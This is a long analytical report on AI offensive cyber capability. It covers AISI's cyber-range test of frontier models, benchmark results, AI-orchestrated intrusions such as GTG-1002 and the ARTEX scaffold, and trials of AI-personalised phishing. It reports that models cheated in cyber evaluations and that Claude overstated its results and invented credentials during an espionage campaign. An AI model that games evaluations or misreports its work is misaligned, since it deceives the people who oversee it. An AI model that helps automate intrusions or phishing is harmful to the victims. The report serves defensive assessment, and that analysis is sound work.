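The setup error, a misconfigured router, let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, including the domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. The models therefore didn't need to take over machines on the edge of the network first, as AISI had intended. AISI described the actual starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is presumed to be inside the network already.

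The models had no login credentials, but their success provides almost no evidence about whether they could get into a network from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models starting both outside and inside it.

The range had automatic endpoint protection, but no security operations centre (the team that investigates alerts and shuts intruders out) and no AI system doing the same job. This matters a great deal for attacks that last 15 or 42 hours. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. An attack that starts on Friday evening could succeed before a company checks its alerts on Monday morning, whereas staff on duty all night might stop it within an hour.

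AISI also had to switch off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because it did not work well inside the simulation. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets in a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. Stolen credentials are one of the main ways intruders move through a Windows network, so Credential Guard could have blocked some routes, but the runs don't show whether it would have blocked all of them.

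The software was also somewhat old, and its latest patches dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the model could have used flaws whose fixes had been available for weeks. Many real companies are at least that far behind, but the result applies less well to organisations that install fixes within days.

Other features of the range are harder to weigh. It was small, with no real users or neglected old systems, and fully on the company's premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. A bigger and messier network would take longer to explore, but it would probably also contain more weaknesses. The objective, recovering the administrator's hash, was also narrow. The hash gives an attacker great power over the research systems, but a criminal would still have to find the valuable data and copy it out.

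Finally, a customer would face the safeguards that AISI had disabled. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests.

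Despite this list, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI was describing the models' ability, which a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could all raise. But the target was missing defenders and protections, so a real network might stop even a model that is more capable than the test showed.

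AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached an objective before treating a completed run as evidence of skill. In Zero Energy, models that used the unintended entry point still had to defeat the protections on the internal systems.

### The NCSC's reading

Haigh's companion post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), advises organisations to act on the result without overstating it. He wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

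The second claim goes beyond what AISI tested and depends on what the NCSC knows about ordinary networks. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If a model can defeat good protections when nobody is watching, it can probably defeat poor ones too, and the NCSC often encounters poor protections. The argument is weakest on initial access, because the router error spared the models most of that work. The share of networks the claim covers is also unspecified. It could be a small minority, which would still be a serious problem for their owners.

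The NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advised them to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, install fixes within hours, monitor continuously, protect administrator accounts, and rehearse their response to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said that the urgency was. Most of these measures address weaknesses that human attackers would also use, so organisations can act without knowing exactly how capable the models are.

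### Known flaws, new flaws and the hardest targets

A cyber range tests many skills at once, so a successful run does not show which of them improved. OpenAI and Irregular have run tests on GPT-6 Astra that help separate these skills.

One of OpenAI's main results is GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the program code in web pages. According to MindFort, a security vendor, the flaws are spread over 13 stable releases of Chrome, and the agent has to make real copies of the browser run code of its choosing. Alex Goryachev reports on his blog that the previous model scored 78.5%. Since 78.5% of 20 is not a whole number, that score presumably averages several attempts or includes partial credit.

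ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes a further comparison on V8 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success rate peaked at nearly 40% with about 75,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached only around 12% with nearly 140,000. If both token figures are averages per attempt, GPT-6 Astra needed about 190,000 tokens per success and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1.2 million. That is roughly a sixfold difference in efficiency, compared with a threefold difference in success rate.

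OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days during testing and combined them in one attack, and that the company informed the software's maintainers. A model can't have memorised a zero-day, as it might a public flaw, so this is better evidence that the model can find new weaknesses. However, two discoveries do not provide a success rate, and an outside check is valuable because OpenAI tested its own product.

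The FrontierCyber suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* requires models to find zero-days in real software and hardware, with a concrete security objective for each challenge. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
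| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The improvement is large almost everywhere, but neither model solved a single Elite challenge. The other difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how well the models performed, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

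A model can score 100% on ExploitBench and zero on Elite challenges because a perfect score only means that nothing in that test was too hard for it. In ExploitBench, the agent has to turn flaws that someone has already found into working attacks, whereas in FrontierCyber it has to find a flaw first and may not find one.

The two zero-days are also compatible with the failures, because finding a flaw somewhere is easier than breaking into one particular system. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success against each of 50 companies, and the attempts are independent. A criminal who will accept any victim and tries all 50 has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, while a spy who needs one specific company's files has a 5% chance. This is also why the NCSC could warn about some share of networks while denying that every hardened organisation was at risk.

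From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate roughly doubled on Irregular's CyScenarioBench but went from 0% to 100% in Zero Energy. When an attack has many stages, a moderate gain in reliability at each stage can produce such a jump. In a hypothetical ten-stage attack where every stage must succeed, a model with an 80% chance at each stage completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8^10), while a model with a 99% chance completes it about 90% of the time. This is a simplification, because real agents can retry a failed stage, but it shows that a range can suddenly go from unsolved to solved without an equally sudden change in the underlying skills.

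Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash showed that a model can be better at breaking into systems than at staying hidden. Irregular's third suite, a set of 22 short challenges, tests evasion separately from network attacks and from finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the challenges at least once. Counting a single success as a solve is especially generous for evasion, because one failed attempt may alert defenders.

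## What do real intrusions show about attackers' use of AI?

Real intrusions involve conditions that most test networks lack, such as staff watching for trouble, years of accumulated mistakes, and attackers seeking money or secrets. However, the evidence from them is less complete. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do but may never learn what happened to the victim. The victim often can't tell from the hostile traffic which steps a model chose, which a person chose, and which came from an ordinary script. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 doesn't show how attackers use AI, because no malicious user was directing the models.

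### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group breached about 15% of its targets.

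The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and copies of Claude examined the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The scaffold handled several targets at once and could resume work after a break of days. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs, so the attackers spent most of their engineering effort connecting those tools to Claude.

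People made three decisions themselves: whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. In both, the person accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time.

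Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests. At their peak, these reached several operations per second, which is faster than any human team can type, so software was very likely issuing the commands. The percentage is less certain because Anthropic does not explain how it weighted different tasks. A minute spent deciding whether to break into a government agency may matter more than an hour of scanning.

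Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. A capture-the-flag task catches such errors automatically, but a real attacker has to check for them. Anthropic says that the operators needed to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting a few minutes, so either the checks were cursory or people did more work than the two examples suggest.

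Outsiders can't verify most of this account. Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have looked for in their own records. It named no victims and did not give its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its report recommends Claude for cyber defence. But only Anthropic had the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and disclosing the misuse of its own product did not obviously make it look good.

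Anthropic says that it notified the authorities and affected organisations and shared information with industry partners. In June 2026, three of its researchers wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that the company continued to share technical indicators with partners. Those partners may have been able to check parts of the account, but public confirmation from a victim or a government would be stronger evidence than further detail from Anthropic.

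Earlier cases involved less autonomy. In an operation Anthropic identified in June 2025, the attacker started with access through compromised VPNs (encrypted connections into a company's network), and people directed the work throughout. Another early example is LameHug, malware from the Russian group APT28. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reports that two MITRE engineers regarded it as a trial run for later AI-driven attacks.

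### What 832 banned accounts show

A single campaign may not show what attackers usually ask a model to do. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough recorded detail to match the activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The table shows some of the most common uses and one of the rarer ones.

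| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a captured machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used the model to program their tools. Only 54 accounts used it to move through a network, the skill that cyber ranges such as The Last Ones mainly test. The data end in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so these attackers had weaker models than the ones that later completed those ranges.

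Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

The score measures how worrying an account looks and does not predict whether its attacks would succeed. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, but part of that gap comes from the scoring itself, which gives lateral movement one of the highest weights. These accounts would tend to score higher even if they never harmed anyone.

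The reported shift from phishing to later stages of an attack is much less certain than the rise in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. The longer analysis describes both as changes in "occurrences" but does not specify whether they are relative or in percentage points. If 40% of accounts had used AI for phishing at first, a relative fall of 8.6% would leave 36.6%, while a fall of 8.6 percentage points would leave 31.4%.

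The shorter account concludes that attackers' use of AI moved from getting into systems to working inside them. The numbers better support the wording of Guru and colleagues, who call the shift "subtle" and say that the most common techniques changed little during the year.

### How the choice of accounts affects the result

The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. The accounts also had to contain enough detail to analyse, which would rarely be true of someone who asked for one phishing email and left. The median of 16 techniques per account therefore probably overstates how many techniques a typical attacker uses AI for. The study does not cover attackers who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines.

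Better detection could also make risk appear to rise when it hasn't, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the increase they report. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 malicious accounts are higher-risk in both halves of a year. In the first half, the developer catches 100 of those and 200 of the others, so higher-risk accounts make up 33% of its sample. In the second half, it gets better at spotting dangerous behaviour and catches 255 higher-risk accounts but still 200 of the others, so the share in its sample rises to 56% while the true share stays at 40%.

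Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to its chance of catching a lower-risk one, had grown to roughly two and a half times what it was before. That is possible in a year when the company was expanding its detection of cyberattacks, but it would be a big change. More likely, better detection and more dangerous use together explain the rise, though the published data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

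The study also bears on whether AI makes weak attackers more capable. According to Anthropic's shorter account, the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. The figures are consistent with this, but they count the techniques for which people used the model. A novice who gets working code for 16 techniques may not manage to use any of it against a real company.

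### ARTEX, a ready-made scaffold

Guru and colleagues expected the scaffold to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and ordinary ones. GTG-1002 had to build its own, but in July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published one called ARTEX on GitHub. It was meant for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) summarises Microsoft's description of how ARTEX works. A user sets the targets and a goal. One model breaks the goal into objectives that the system can check, other agents plan and carry out the attack, and a final agent reports the results. According to Microsoft, ARTEX uses existing tools and adds no new attack techniques. But it connects the steps, so a person doesn't have to read each result and decide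 what to do next.

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, government bodies, hospitals and semiconductor firms. Phillips (2026), in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (an administrator's rights or something close to them) in under three hours. On 25 November, Microsoft said it had seen six groups use ARTEX, four linked to China and two linked to North Korea.

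After reports of abuse, Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied involvement in the attacks. By then other people had copied the program, and there is also a commercial version. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Check Point Research, part of a security company, identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels, of which 1,608 were open to the public internet. These numbers show how widely the program had spread, but not how many of its users were criminals. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) makes the same point about the FBI's count of exposed panels, and notes that the FBI's alert does not identify any hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

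ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to others, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they combined reasonable ability with low cost and few visible safeguards against this kind of use. Many attackers evidently did not need the most capable model available. This limits what developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can achieve by restricting their own products, and it makes the ARTEX attacks poor evidence of what criminals could do with a model like GPT-6 Astra.

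The FBI also noted that ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms. ARTEX is hard to stop because its speed gives defenders little time to respond before the attacker reaches the objective. The NCSC's Peter Haigh had the same concern about the Zero Energy runs.

### South Korea and ConnectWise

The clearest harm to individuals was the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike, a US security company, said in October that the suspect was probably a 26-year-old based in China who had used ARTEX with Claude Code. It had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, partly because it had found Chinese-language prompts.

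The ConnectWise case affected far more organisations but is harder to interpret. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' IT. Customers of its Cloud Backup service had given the backup application access to their Microsoft 365 tenants (each organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud service). Attackers obtained the application's credentials, which let them sign in as the application without any employee's password. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state.

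The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, but some news reports say they gained access to that many. Microsoft, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), says the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to the tenants. The FBI's statement of 17 November, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026), also refers to "attempted authentication". However, Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert says the compromise "enabled access" to the tenants, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) also describes the figure as access.

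Huntress, a security company, provided a better indication of successful access. It found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins in more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Huntress saw fewer than half as many tenants as Microsoft counted, so the true number of successes may be higher. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the attackers read or copied data. ConnectWise took several services offline and found no sign that the attackers had compromised its customers' existing backups.

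Microsoft's detailed figures link the widely repeated rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute to a different operation from the one involving the 2,250 tenants, although its summary mentions the two numbers together. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, with a peak of 2,900 failures in one minute, and Microsoft saw no successes. When the group used the stolen credentials to sign in to customers' tenants, it succeeded more than 200 times in under four minutes, or more than 50 times a minute.

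It is also unclear how much of the ConnectWise attack needed AI. Microsoft says ARTEX accelerated scanning, password guessing and the abuse of application permissions. Huntress saw the attackers go through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that a script was working from a list. Both can be true, because an agent can write and run a script. But people have written scripts of this kind for decades, and the decisive step was stealing ConnectWise's credentials. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers stole them.

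### Claims with less evidence

On 12 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he offered no evidence for the link to a Chinese model and that Chinese state media denied it. His statement is the only support for the claim that AI was involved, so the case can't count as evidence of what AI adds to an attack. Bessent also told CNBC that AI attacks all come from Chinese models, which is wrong if Anthropic and CrowdStrike are right about how attackers used Claude.

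The Vanguard USA reports a CrowdStrike finding that Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Nearly 13 breaches a day would be remarkable, but "breach" may be too strong a word, because the same article is among those that reported attempted sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers as access. Investigators in Japan found ARTEX on six overseas servers that were targeting about 80 businesses, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. Those 80 are also targets, not confirmed breaches.

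Amazon's evidence is more direct, because Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking decoy systems it had set up. The most prominent campaign, between 3 October and 5 November, stole credentials for commercial AI models and used them to run its search for more at the victims' expense. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems. An agent's own report of success is not good evidence of a break-in, as the invented credentials in the GTG-1002 case showed.

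### Faster attacks and weaker attackers

GTG-1002 provides the best evidence that AI speeds attackers up. The model worked on several targets at once, at a rate no person could match, and needed only minutes of human attention for hours of work. Storm-0940 was also fast, gaining privileged access in under three hours in several intrusions. A skilled team with good scripts can also move quickly, so only a comparison with the group's earlier intrusions would show how much of that speed came from ARTEX. The failed password guessing shows that speed alone may achieve nothing, as almost 98% of it ran into locked accounts.

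It is harder to show that AI extends what weak attackers can do, because this requires knowing what they could have done without it. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. That is a judgement about the tool's capabilities, and the best-documented users don't fit the description. GTG-1002 was well resourced, and Storm-0940 had been active since 2021. Check Point accessed the databases of ten ARTEX users who had misconfigured their systems, which suggests carelessness but doesn't prove a lack of skill.

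The South Korean case comes closest to showing uplift, since a single suspect may have stolen data from several institutions. The evidence would be strong if he had little hacking experience, but CrowdStrike gives his likely age and location without describing his ability. By contrast, Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* concluded that in an earlier campaign against these devices, which companies use as firewalls, AI made the attackers more efficient at scale but did not replace technical skill.

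The table sets out the main cases. Where it mentions ARTEX, the operators at least chose the targets and the goal.

| Case | Who reports it | What the model did | What people did | Confirmed harm | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Most of the work from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | Built the scaffold, chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of intrusions, confirmed only by Anthropic | Speed |
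| South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | FBI and CrowdStrike, via Phillips | Ran in ARTEX and Claude Code; division of work unclear | Used ARTEX; further role unclear | Theft of data about roughly 67,000 people | Possibly new reach |
| Storm-0940's password guessing, October 2026 | Microsoft, via Tom's Hardware | Automated the attempts through ARTEX | Used ARTEX | None observed | Neither, despite the high rate of attempts |
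| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Microsoft and Huntress, via Tom's Hardware | Helped to exploit stolen credentials through ARTEX | Stole ConnectWise's credentials, by a method not publicly known; used ARTEX | Sign-ins to more than 300 tenants; services offline | Speed, though ordinary scripts may explain part of it |
| Theft of AI credentials, October to November 2026 | Amazon, via IBTimes UK | Searched for credentials through ARTEX | Used ARTEX | Attacks on decoys; other results unverified | Neither |
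| French supermarkets, 2026 | Bessent, via Freedom Bunker | Unknown | Unknown | Loss of refrigeration, with no evidence that AI was involved | Neither |

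## Does phishing written by AI deceive people better?

Phishing emails that a language model has tailored to each recipient get more clicks than generic ones. It is less certain whether they do as well as emails written by an expert. One small trial found equal click rates, but in a much larger one the expert's emails got more than twice as high a click rate as the models'. The results in which AI beat people come from long text conversations, where a model has advantages it lacks in a single email.

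The email trials also used models that are now old. No published trial appears to have counted clicks on phishing written by a model released in 2026.

### The 2024 trial of automated spear phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and emails at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers named their university and field and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks.

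The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of about 25. An ordinary phishing email got clicks from 12% of its group, and one written by human experts got clicks from 54%. An AI tool that researched each person online and wrote the email by itself also got 54%. When a person checked the tool's work and sometimes corrected it, the rate was 56%.

The AI emails' lead over ordinary phishing is too large to be chance, but their tie with the experts' emails is weak evidence that the two work equally well. With 25 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −28 to +28 percentage points, so the AI emails could be much better or much worse than the experts'.

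The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one good template for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, while the tool wrote to each person about that person's own work. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the experts would have done if they had researched every recipient too.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, while emails by people using psychological techniques got up to 79%. In the 2024 trial, the AI rate was 10 points higher and the human rate was 25 points lower, so different human emails or different volunteers may largely explain why AI seems to have caught up.

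*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, June 2026), a journal article, gives the same click rates. Its emails date from 2024, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

### A field experiment with 7,741 university employees

Czybik and colleagues tested personalised phishing on a much larger scale, as part of regular security training at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The employees had not volunteered and could not opt out, so the results do not depend on who chose to take part. However, the university warned them about the phishing exercise a week in advance.

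A web search found public information about 4,010 of the employees. For 3,310 of them, small language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised this information and wrote an individual email. For another 100, chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand, with five minutes to read and two to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a password-reset message adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

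Recipients clicked on 24 of the 99 delivered emails that the researcher personalised (24.2%) and 330 of the 3,177 delivered emails that the models personalised (10.4%). The paper gives the models' rate as 10.0% because it divides by emails sent, not delivered. The generic emails had the lowest click rates, at 3.7% for GPT-4o's invitation and 4.1% for the password reset.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, but most people who received a generic email had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

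| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by models | Generic, by GPT-4o | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, GPT-4o's generic email averaged about 6.8% and the human-written one 4.9%. Personalised emails did about one and a half times as well as GPT-4o's generic email and twice as well as the human one. The exact ratios are uncertain because each generic rate in the lower three rows comes from only about 100 people, but personalised emails came out ahead in all three. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute involved in the study, puts the advantage over generic phishing at 2.4 times, but in the paper that figure is the researcher's advantage over the models.

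That lead is the best evidence that an expert can still beat a model. The researcher had the same information and used the same invented senders as the models, and the 95% interval for the researcher's click rate runs from about 17% to 34%, well above the models' 10.4%. But the models were far from the frontier, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In a small side trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the small models had. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's result as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but they give no reason why a better model could not beat one person who spent seven minutes on each email.

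Some evidence also suggests that phishing emails written by models and by people deceive equally well when nobody tailors them to individuals. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two kinds of email across roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. In lateral phishing, the message comes from an account inside the victim's organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the models' emails could match the human ones.

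### When personal details help

The Braunschweig employees with the most publicly available information about them clicked on personalised emails about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that emails based on long profiles matched the facts in those profiles less closely, which made the personalisation vaguer. These employees may also have been more careful, although they clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues.

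A survey of 180 working adults in the United States suggests that details make phishing emails more persuasive only if they fit the recipient. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails with four levels of detail, from just the workplace's name to a coworker's name and a shared project. The odds that a participant chose "open the link" rose by 28% with each level. A person with a 20% chance of choosing the link at the lowest level would therefore have about a 34% chance at the highest. Participants found details convincing if these matched their job and routine, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

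These participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and they had supplied the details themselves. A criminal would have to find the coworker's name first and might get it wrong. The survey helps explain why some messages convince people, but participants said whether they would click, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they do.

### What a click measures

A click shows that someone opened a link, but not that they would have typed in a password or that an attacker could have used it. In the 2024 trial and in Braunschweig, the link led to a survey or an explanation of the exercise, so the researchers did not learn what would have happened on a fake login page. In a real attack, the person might have noticed the wrong address there, or the account might have required a second proof of identity.

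Ranking phishing emails by clicks can put them in the wrong order. Suppose an attacker who wants passwords sends two emails to 1,000 people each. The first promises something intriguing and gets 100 clicks, but only 10 of those people enter their password. The second looks like a dull notice from the IT department and gets only 50 clicks, but 20 of those people enter their password.

Click rates can also understate how convincing a message is, because some recipients never read it. In the 2024 trial, only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week.

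In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by AI to 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link, which opened a page about the study. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", a term readers could easily take to mean that they did more than click.

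One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor. He said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

The study had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective. It also can't rank the models. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models succeeded and none of DeepSeek's 40 did, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The 11% is close to the 12% for ordinary phishing in the 2024 trial, but the two groups of people were too different for the comparison to mean much.

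Volunteers also differ from real targets. The older adults knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them cautious. The university volunteers expected messages related to their field, so an invitation to a research project may have seemed normal. A criminal can choose victims who handle payments, write to them on a busy day and try again a month later. A difference between two groups in the same trial is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than either group's click rate.

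### Scoring phishing without human subjects

Sending deceptive emails to people takes time and raises ethical problems. For this reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails based on social media posts, asked people to rate messages instead of sending them to targets. Other testers use models in place of people. In an early example, Meta's 2024 set of security tests, CyberSecEval 3, one model gets a goal and a description of a target, then writes to a second model that plays the target and may reply. Another model reads the exchange and scores how convincing the attacker was.

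Testing phishing emails on a model that plays the victim is fast, and testers can repeat the test with every new model. But a good score may not mean that more people would click. The simulated victim processes every word without distraction, while an employee may be reading on a phone between meetings. The employee may also have just ordered something from the company that the email imitates, or may ask a colleague about the email.

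A simulated victim's click rate can also depend largely on the tester's instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that models handling email could fail more than 97% of the time under some instructions, compared with roughly 9% to 20% for people in controlled phishing simulations. The researchers had looked for instructions that made the models fail, so 97% is not typical.

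The judge model's ratings may also differ from people's responses. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious it found 363 phishing emails, including the 51 AI-written ones from their 2024 trial. It flagged all but ten. Recipients had clicked on more than half of the 51, so Claude must have flagged most of the emails that fooled someone, and as a judge of the attacker's work it would have rated them poorly. The wording of the question matters too, since models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was.

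A further problem arises if the attacking model can revise its message until the judge approves it. In *SpearBot* (2024), according to Czybik and colleagues, one model rewrote its emails until a second model no longer flagged them as suspicious. This may produce better phishing, or only emails that pass the second model's check. *SpearBot* also tested the emails on people, but only through a questionnaire given to 20 participants, all with a background in cybersecurity.

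Simulated scores could be useful for comparing models, even if the numbers are wrong, if they rank the models correctly. To check this, testers would need to have models score a set of messages, send the same messages to people and see whether the two rankings agree.

Testing phishing on a model is realistic only when the real target is an AI agent. This is becoming more common as payment companies let agents spend money for their users. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents from ten models against social engineering scams. Every model verified requests on its own initiative in fewer than a third of cases, even when it had the tools to do so. These results are useful for judging agents but provide little evidence about how a person would respond.

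### A week of conversation with a scammer

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and senior staff still took over when it was time to get the money.

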